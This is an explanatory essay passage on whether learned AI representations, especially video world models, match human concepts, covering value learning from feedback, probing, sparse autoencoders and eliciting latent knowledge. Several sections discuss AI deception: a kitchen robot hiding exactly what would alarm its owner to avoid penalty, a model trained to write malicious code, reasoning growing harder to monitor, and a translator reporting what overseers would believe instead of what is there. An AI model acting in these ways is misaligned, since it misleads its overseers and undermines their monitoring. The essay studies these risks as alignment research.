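The same thing happens when people give feedback on actions. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analyse a learner that predicts the value of a new action from its similarity to actions people have already judged. In a simple case with two judged actions, the prediction is

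$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_{\text{new}}\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + c_{\text{old}}}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the judgments, $c_{\text{new}}$ is how similar the new action is to each of the old ones, and $c_{\text{old}}$ is how similar those two are to each other.

Suppose the owner gives the robot −1 for taking a flatmate's yoghurt and −1 for taking a guest's umbrella, and the robot treats these two actions as having a similarity of 0.5. It then considers taking a neighbour's bicycle. If it gives this action a similarity of 0.6 to each of the other two, as a person might, it predicts a score of −0.8. If it sees moving a bicycle as a very different kind of action, with a similarity of 0.15, it predicts only −0.2 and may have to take the bicycle to find out how the owner would score it. In this model, a mistake about how new actions resemble old ones does more harm than an equally large mistake about how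 the old ones resemble each other.

### Experiments with few labels

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested how well 491 image networks learn new categories from 1 to 80 labelled pictures each. They also compared how similar the networks found different pictures with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The networks that best matched the human judgments learned best, but those that matched them least did better than those in the middle.

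Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this pattern from information theory. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object by saying which of two familiar things it resembles more. If the student's representation disagrees with the teacher's on a share ε of such comparisons, each comparison carries only

$$1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. A student who disagrees on 10% needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons as one who always agrees, and a student who disagrees on 30% needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the comparisons are useless. A student who disagrees on 90% does as well as one who disagrees on 10%, because it can reverse everything the teacher says.

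The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested the networks on unusual pictures of familiar categories. The table gives average accuracy for the five networks closest to people, five in the middle and the five furthest away.

| Pictures | Closest to people | Middle | Furthest from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that mislead most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other versions of objects | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
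| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The theory probably doesn't explain why the networks furthest from people did well. A network whose similarities were unrelated to ours would still agree with us on about half of the comparisons, and the theory treats that level of agreement as the worst case. To benefit from disagreement, the network would have to disagree with us on most of them. It seems more likely that these networks had some other useful way of arranging pictures. Networks of the same design also tended to cluster, so design may explain part of the pattern.

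Similarity to people accounted for about 20% of the differences in how well the networks learned from one example per category. The link was weaker for pictures of clothes and weakest for handwritten digits, which looked least like the pictures that people had judged. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that a human-like representation is often enough for learning from few examples, but not necessary. This weakens the divergence view's warning about everyday objects, because a system that represents objects differently from people could still learn their names quickly. However, all 491 networks had trained on photographs with human labels, not on video.

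Wynn and colleagues then tested values, using 50 short descriptions of actions they had written, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They asked people how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. They also took similarities between the descriptions from 16 text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and from four versions of GPT. A simple learner received one model's similarities, then repeatedly chose among 25 of the actions and got rewards based on people's moral ratings. After 1,000 choices, it chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

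Learners with more human-like similarities earned more reward and chose fewer immoral actions, both during and after learning. The same was true for most of the ten values the researchers tested, including fairness and honesty. Human-like similarities no longer helped when the researchers replaced the moral ratings with the number of characters in each description, which makes sense because people don't judge actions by the length of their descriptions.

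Human-like similarities gave no significant advantage, however, in predicting how difficult the new actions were. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on a person's abilities. Yudkowsky would expect this result for a reflective concept, but one such result is weak evidence for his view.

An earlier simulation in the same paper found correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 between human-likeness and reward. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers calculated the "human" similarities from the moral scores that the learner had to predict. The experiment with real judgments is better evidence, but all its representations came from language models, and all its raters were English speakers in the United States. A video learner would have to recognise the illegal items at the post office before it could compare picking them up with anything else.

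Engineers can adjust the representation a model learns in training. Garcia and Isik corrected how V-JEPA models grouped clips of social interactions, without rating the interactions as good or bad. A household robot might need this kind of feedback before it could learn much from ratings of its behaviour.

### A person who doesn't see the shortcut

Feedback can also mislead a system that doesn't take the person's concepts into account. In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery, but she can reach it only through a building she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

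Rane and colleagues propose inferring two things together from the path a person takes, her reward *R* and her understanding *C* of the situation:

$$P(R, C \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid R, C)\, P(R, C)$$

To put invented numbers on this, suppose the observer starts with no idea which place Alice prefers, and people go to their preferred place 95% of the time if they can reach it. An observer who assumes that she knows the shortcut will put the chance that she prefers the bakery at only 5%. If the observer allows a 50% chance that she doesn't know about it, the answer is

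$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 1}{(0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 1) + (0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1)} = 0.35$$

so the observer should remain unsure and watch her somewhere else.

In simulated mazes, a program that inferred both things correctly identified a person's preferred goal, even though she reached it in only one of three mazes. A program that inferred only rewards confidently picked the wrong goal. When 100 people judged the same paths, their answers were closer to those of the first program.

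A robot might understand the kitchen better than its owner does and still make this mistake. If she puts her hand on a hot hob that looks cold, a robot with a thermal camera should conclude that she doesn't know it is hot, rather than that she wants to burn herself. The robot needs a model of her concepts, though it can keep its own finer ones. Rane and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The maze experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that the system has to represent our concepts, whether or not it uses them for its own predictions.

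### Sharing a concept without sharing an aim

A system can have our concept of harm and not care about harm. In the cost functions that LeCun proposes, the same internal measure of harm could count against a plan, count in its favour or have no effect, depending on a single weight. The system's predictions would be equally good in all three cases. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* points out that nobody expects a cruise missile to stop itself from exploding because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be different. If its goal is to explode, a better understanding of death gives it no reason to stop, unless understanding a moral fact is enough to motivate any sufficiently intelligent system. Some philosophers believe this about people, but engineers can hardly assume that it holds for AI systems.

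Shared concepts can also make a system better at misleading us. Suppose the kitchen robot loses reward whenever its owner sees something she considers dangerous. A robot with a poor concept of danger will hide some harmless things and leave real dangers visible, so she will soon notice that something is wrong. A robot that shares her concept can predict exactly what would alarm her and hide only that. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, an early research plan from Yudkowsky's institute, expected systems smarter than people to have incentives to manipulate and deceive their operators by default. Sharing the operators' concepts would make it easier for a system to act on those incentives, though it wouldn't create them.

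Defenders of the convergence view can accept all of this and still expect shared concepts to greatly reduce the problem. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that the hypothesis, if true, would "dramatically simplify" alignment, because many systems would learn the same concepts that human values are about. Wentworth hopes eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that finds the natural abstractions in an environment and writes them in a standard form. Engineers could then look up the concept "child" instead of hoping that a set of labelled clips conveys it.

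Even without such a tool, they would need few labels. If a robot has a million concepts and one of them is "spill", 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to find it, provided each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates:

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

The owner's 20 clips did much worse because they all separated the same two groups of situations. If the robot had no concept with the same boundaries as "spill", she would have to build one from its other concepts and might need far more labels.

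Those who hold the divergence view reply that finding nearly the right concept may not help. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's post, argues that an approximation of human values is almost never good enough once a system optimises for it, because plans that look good to people differ from plans that are good. A rough concept of a spill may be enough for wiping the floor, but a robot that invents new plans for keeping a child safe needs the right concept of safety.

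## What the answer changes for reading a system's internal states

A robot planning how to keep a toddler safe may come up with a plan its engineer never considered. Before the robot acts, she would like to know what it predicts will happen and whether it has detected the toddler under a blanket. She could ask a language model to explain its plan, but with a system that learned from video, she has to interpret the lists of numbers that make up its internal states. How hard that is depends partly on whether the system sorts the world into the same categories as people do.

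### What makes a language model readable

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for mistakes or bad intentions. This advantage may not last. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

Researchers can also examine what a language model doesn't write down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which describes an internal state by the words that state makes more likely.

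1. They run the model on 1,000 texts. At a chosen layer, they calculate how a small change in the internal state would change the model's final state, both at that point in the text and later.
2. They average the results over all positions and texts. This leaves the effects that a state usually has, and removes those that depend on one particular text.
3. To read a new state, they multiply it by this average. They then apply the table of weights with which the model itself turns a final state into a score for every word.
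4. The words with the highest scores describe the state.

As a formula,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer ℓ and position *t*, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the final state at the same or a later position, and *W* the table of weights. The other two operations only rescale the numbers.

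In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" part of the model's internal state with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, the model had to calculate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", though neither word was in the sentence. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

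The lens covers only concepts that the model can express as a single unit of its vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A few of these word directions together never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the internal state, so even for a language model, most of that state has no description in words. Yet the part these directions can reproduce largely determines the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of various concepts into this part and the rest, then tried to change the model's answer with each. Using the first part put the intended answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

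V-JEPA 2 has no vocabulary, so there is nothing to use as *W*. Murphy and Brostow could apply the lens to image classifiers because these have an output for each named class, but V-JEPA 2's predictor outputs lists of unnamed numbers. An engineer could calculate how a change in an internal state affects those numbers, but the result would be another list to interpret. She also couldn't borrow names by rotating a language model's word directions into V-JEPA 2, because fitting the rotation requires outputs that both networks have names for.

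A system that predicts pixels at least produces a picture. If it loses track of a mug behind a cereal box, anyone can see that the mug is missing from the predicted frame. Liu (2026) points out in *Probing the Latent World* that JEPA models lack this check too. But even a picture shows only how the system predicts things will look. A predicted frame of a visitor holding a pan doesn't show whether the system treats the pan as the visitor's.

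### Where video models encode motion

Without words or pictures to examine, researchers mostly rely on probes. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE v2. The first task was to tell possible from impossible clips in IntPhys, a set of simple scenes on which V-JEPA's prediction error had already distinguished the two very well.

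In the early layers, the probes were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy rose steeply to 85–95%. It was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output. All three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE v2 showed this pattern, but the smaller VideoMAE v2 models did not show it reliably.

An engineer who reads only the last layer could therefore miss something that an earlier layer encodes more clearly. But a probe of a middle layer may recover facts that no longer reach V-JEPA 2's predictor in a usable form, because the predictor normally receives the last layer. When Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on different layers of the smallest V-JEPA 2, those that received middle layers were best at detecting impossible events from prediction error.

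One test of what the networks encode about motion used clips of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could recover the speed from the earliest layers, but the direction only from about a third of the way through. Before that point, the information about direction depended on where the ball was in the frame, so a probe trained on one half of the frame did badly on the other. In later layers the probe worked on both halves, which brings the encoding closer to our concept of moving left, which we apply wherever the movement happens.

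Many individual units also responded most strongly to one direction, and together their preferred directions covered the full circle. Neurons in the motion areas of the primate brain are organised similarly. This is some support for the convergence view, at least for a basic physical property.

### Why a decodable concept can be hard to change

Joseph and colleagues then measured how widely the network spreads this information. They trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the representation it used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until the probes did no better than chance. This took 40 to 50 rounds for direction, and up to 80 near the output, but only about 20 for the judgement of possible or impossible.

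A probe needs only one of these parts to work, but anyone who wants to change the concept has to change nearly all of them. Suppose, as a simplification, that 40 parts each store −1 for a ball moving left and +1 for a ball moving right, and that later layers use the average. If an engineer changes one part from −1 to +1, the average becomes

$$\frac{39 \times (-1) + 1}{40} = -0.95$$

and the later layers still compute with a ball moving left.

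The real network behaved much like this. When Joseph and colleagues edited the representation along a single probe's direction, the motion the probes decoded afterwards was still more than 80° from the target, compared with an average of 90° for a random direction. When they edited it along all the probes' directions at once, the error fell below half a degree. In language models, by contrast, researchers can often change even complex behaviour, such as refusing a request, by editing one or a few directions.

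The experiment measured success by what probes decoded from the edited representation, so it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 causally uses motion direction. Testing that would require giving the edited representation to the model's predictor and checking whether the ball's predicted position changes to match the edit.

A physics engine, the program that moves objects in a video game, stores an object's direction once and uses it for everything. If V-JEPA 2 worked this way, the probes that detect direction and the probes that detect whether an event is possible should rely on some of the same parts of the representation. Joseph and colleagues found little overlap. In most layers, the average angle between the two sets of probe directions was 69° to 75°.

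That may not sound like a right angle, but it is what unrelated sets would give. The smallest V-JEPA 2 has 1,024 numbers in each list, and in several layers the probes for direction covered 128 dimensions of this space. A random line then has an expected share of

$$\frac{128}{1024} = 12.5\%$$

of its squared length inside those 128 dimensions, which corresponds to an angle of about 69°. The overlap that Joseph and colleagues measured, 7–13%, also matches what chance predicts for sets of these sizes.

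The angles alone don't establish their conclusion that V-JEPA 2 doesn't reuse its encoding of direction to determine whether a movement is possible. A program that adds two numbers stores the sum in a new place, even though it used both numbers to compute it. V-JEPA 2 could likewise use the ball's direction to compute that a movement is impossible, then store the result in an unrelated place.

In a further, more informative experiment, Joseph and colleagues blocked some of the connections that layers about a third of the way through the model use to combine information from different patches and moments. They then tested whether probes could still recover the direction of motion (1 is perfect), the possible-or-impossible judgement (50% is chance) and the category of an ordinary photograph.

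| Blocked connections | Direction of motion | Possible or impossible | Category of photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Between nearby places | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Between nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both, over shorter distances | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

When connections between nearby moments were blocked, the probes could still decode the direction of motion but could no longer distinguish possible from impossible. When both kinds of connection were blocked, the probes could barely decode direction, yet they still distinguished possible from impossible at above-chance accuracy. So making this distinction takes more than the direction of motion, and the probes can still partly make it when little information about direction remains.

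If a robot may not share human concepts, two accurate probes don't establish that it connects the things they detect. Suppose one probe correctly indicates that a child is moving towards the stove, and another that something dangerous is about to happen. An engineer would naturally infer that the robot expects danger because of the child's movement, as a person would. But the warning might depend on something else that usually happens at the same time, such as an adult turning around quickly, and it would then fail when the adult isn't looking.

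The result is less of a problem for the convergence view than it seems, because psychologists disagree about whether people have anything like a mental physics engine. Some think people judge physical events by separate rules of thumb. A video learner that does the same might be more like us than one that simulates the events.

### Looking for units that nobody labelled

Probes can find only the categories that researchers think to look for. Researchers can instead have software divide the representation into units, and then check whether people recognise them. If the convergence view is right, many of the units should correspond to human concepts. If the divergence view is right, the software should find stable units that nobody can name.

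Liu tried this with V-JEPA 2 in March 2026. He froze the encoder and trained a small program to replace each patch's list of numbers with whichever of eight symbols had the closest typical list. The most common symbol in a clip stood for the whole clip. He compared pairs of activities, such as archery and marching.

Nearly every clip got the same symbol, including all the archery clips and about 70% of the marching clips. The remaining marching clips got one of two other symbols. For two equally common activities, a symbol that identified the activity perfectly would carry one bit of information about the activity. Liu's symbols carried 0.117 bits for archery and marching, and 0.036 bits for each of the other two pairs.

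He reports odds of less than one in ten billion that the difference between archery and marching is due to luck. As he acknowledges, however, this calculation treats the 1,568 patches of a clip as independent observations, although there were only nine or ten clips of each activity. With ten of each, the result amounts to three clips out of 20 with an unusual symbol, all of them marching. The probability that three randomly chosen clips would all show the same activity is

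$$2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = \frac{240}{1140} \approx 0.21$$

so this would happen by luck about one time in five. For archery and bowling, the difference comes down to roughly one clip.

Liu suggests that V-JEPA 2 stores different activities close together because they share so much physics, including gravity and the way human bodies move. He also notes that eight symbols may be too few, and he plans to try 32 or 64. Until then, the experiment provides little evidence for or against shared concepts.

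*Sparse autoencoders* can find far more units. They are small networks that rewrite a representation as a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b$$

Here *x* is the original list for one patch and *z* is the longer one, in which TopK keeps only the largest numbers. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$, comes close to *x*. Because only a few numbers in *z* can be active at a time, researchers hope each of these numbers, which they call *features*, will stand for one recognisable thing.

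Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to DINOv2 and a version of VideoMAE, using clips of hand movements. The autoencoders converted the models' lists of 768 numbers into lists of 6,144, with 64 active in each. Some of the resulting features were easy to recognise. One responded to flat surfaces, and another responded to clips of someone pushing an object off a table, most strongly at the hand.

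But the features were unsteady from frame to frame. For DINOv2, the average correlation between a feature's values in neighbouring frames was 0.277, compared with 0.435 for the original numbers. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in the third frame, absent in the fourth and back in the sixth, so an alarm based on it would have gaps in the middle of an event. Dokme and Vishwanath fixed this by rewarding the autoencoder for steady features, but the steadier the features were, the less accurately they reproduced the original numbers. Even with little weight on steadiness, the features accounted for only 31–42% of the variation in those numbers, so someone who read only the features would miss whatever a robot computes from the rest.

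It is also unclear how to measure whether features make sense to people. One common score is high when the clips that activate a feature are similar. When each network was used to measure similarity for its own features, VideoMAE's scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's only 0.32–0.37. When Dokme and Vishwanath used CLIP to measure similarity for both, each scored about 0.68. CLIP had learned from captions, so this fairer comparison relied on human language.

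*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with features from image networks. A language model read captions of the image patches that activated a feature and guessed what they had in common. A language model then used this guess to predict how strongly the feature would respond to patches of other images. The better the prediction, the higher the feature's score. A survey of users supported this measure, but the usual measures didn't agree with it or with each other. An engineer therefore can't assume that a feature matches a human concept just because it is rarely active or distinct from other features. The new measure is biased too, since a feature can score well only if captions mention what it responds to.

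*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results: features from several kinds of vision model are interpretable, and changing them can reliably steer what an image generator draws. This is better evidence than a probe can give that a model causally uses the features. But the generators in the study, such as Stable Diffusion, work from written descriptions, so they had already learned to organise pictures by words.

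### Attaching a language model

Connecting a video learner to a language model and asking it questions may seem simpler. V-JEPA 2's developers did this with an encoder trained without text. A small connecting network, the *projector*, converts each list of numbers from the encoder into the format the language model uses for words, so the model processes the clip as if it were part of the question.

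In training, the projector first learns from captioned pictures. The whole system then learns to answer questions about pictures, and finally to describe videos and answer questions about them. In one comparison, the developers kept the encoders frozen and used the same language model and the same 18 million examples each time. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. In the second test, an answer counts only if the system is right about both of two very similar videos.

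| Encoder | What it learned from | Average of seven tests | Pairs of similar videos | Perception and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 45.7 | 22.4 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Pictures with captions | 48.1 | 26.2 | 72.4 |
| Perception Encoder | Pictures with captions | 49.1 | 26.7 | 72.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video only | 52.3 | 31.1 | 72.0 |

With 88.5 million examples and a slightly larger language model, a system built on V-JEPA 2 reached 44.5% on the pairs and 84.0% on perception and memory. The best earlier systems of similar size had reached 39.9% and 82.7%.

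These results show that V-JEPA 2 keeps much of the information needed to answer people's questions about a video, even though it had never received a caption, and that a network can learn to put that information into words. Only the encoder changed between the systems compared, so the language model's own knowledge can't explain why V-JEPA 2 did better than the other encoders.

The language model could still account for much of the score. Liu calls this the *attribution problem*. A language model can give a fluent and accurate description by drawing on information about the world from its training, even if the encoder supplies little structured information. The language model in the comparison had seven billion weights and the encoder one billion, so the language model had ample capacity to build a concept itself. The worry about powerful probes is much more serious here.

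Suppose the kitchen robot's world model has the category "low, unsteady mover", which covers both toddlers and old dogs. Its representation also contains information about fur, clothes and the height of the table. A language model could use these details to correctly identify "a toddler", while the robot's planner still uses the broader category. The owner would then be wrong to conclude from the answer that the robot plans differently for toddlers and old dogs.

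The encoder produces the same output for the identical clips of the borrowed and the stolen pan, so any difference between two answers must come from the language model or the wording of the question. If the answer is "She is borrowing a pan", it is a guess based on how people usually behave.

Engineers can test how much the language model contributes to the answers by giving it the question with the wrong video, or none, and seeing how far its score falls. To find out whether the robot itself uses the concept, they could edit the representation until the language model's answer changes from "dog" to "toddler", then check whether the robot's forecast changes too. Training the encoder together with the language model improves the answers, but the encoder would then have learned from text, so its concepts would no longer be those of a system trained only on video.

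### What is there and what a person would believe

Even if the translator is good and the robot's world model represents the toddler under the blanket, the translator may still say that there is no child in the room. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and trick the camera into showing it still in place. The system might be able to predict all this, but someone watching the video would believe that the diamond is safe.

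People train the translator by rewarding answers they think are right. It could learn to report what the system represents, or what a person watching the video would believe. The two kinds of translator give the same answers whenever people are right.

Suppose a rater labels 1,000 clips from the kitchen as "child" or "no child". In ten of them, a toddler is under a blanket. The robot's world model represents her, but the rater doesn't notice her. The table shows how many of the rater's labels each kind of translator would match.

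| Labels used for training | Reports what the system represents | Reports what the rater would believe |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 as the rater gave them | 990 | 1,000 |
| Only the 990 correct ones | 990 | 990 |
| All 1,000, after someone has looked under the blankets | 1,000 | 990 |

Training on the rater's own labels favours the wrong translator. Removing the mistaken labels only produces a tie, because both translators fit the remaining labels equally well, as "green" and "grue" fit the same observations. Correcting the mistaken labels favours the right translator, but the system might instead learn to report what a person would believe after looking under the blanket. That translator would still be wrong about anything even a careful person would miss.

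One proposal is to prefer the simpler translator when two fit the labels equally well. Whether this helps depends on which of the three views is right.

If the convergence view is right, the system has something close to our concept of a child, and the honest translator only has to read out that concept. The dishonest translator has to work out what a person would believe, which should take more steps, so a preference for simplicity favors the honest one. But "a child is visible in the picture" is almost as simple as "there is a child in the room", and engineers need clips of hidden children to tell which of the two a translator is reporting. A system that has learned our concepts may also have learned the concept of what somebody believes, in which case the dishonest translator is simple too.

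On the divergence view, the preference for a simpler translator could do harm. An honest translator has to convert the system's unfamiliar concepts into ours, and that conversion may get longer as the system becomes more capable. A model of what people would believe doesn't have to grow in the same way, because people stay as they are. Beyond some point, the simpler translator would just report what we already think. Some questions may not even have an honest answer, because nothing in the system corresponds to what we are asking about.

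If the partial-overlap view is right, how hard it is to read the robot's internal states depends on the question. The robot may well represent whether something is under the blanket, and people can check a translator's answers by lifting the blanket. With enough checked examples, the translator could become reliable about hidden objects. But the robot may not represent whether the owner agreed to lend her pan. A translator trained on human answers will still produce an answer, which can only be what a person would guess from the video. Better tools for reading the network wouldn't help, but the robot could ask the owner. The risk is that the translator's answers will sound equally confident on both questions, and that people who have found it right about hidden objects will believe its answers about permission.
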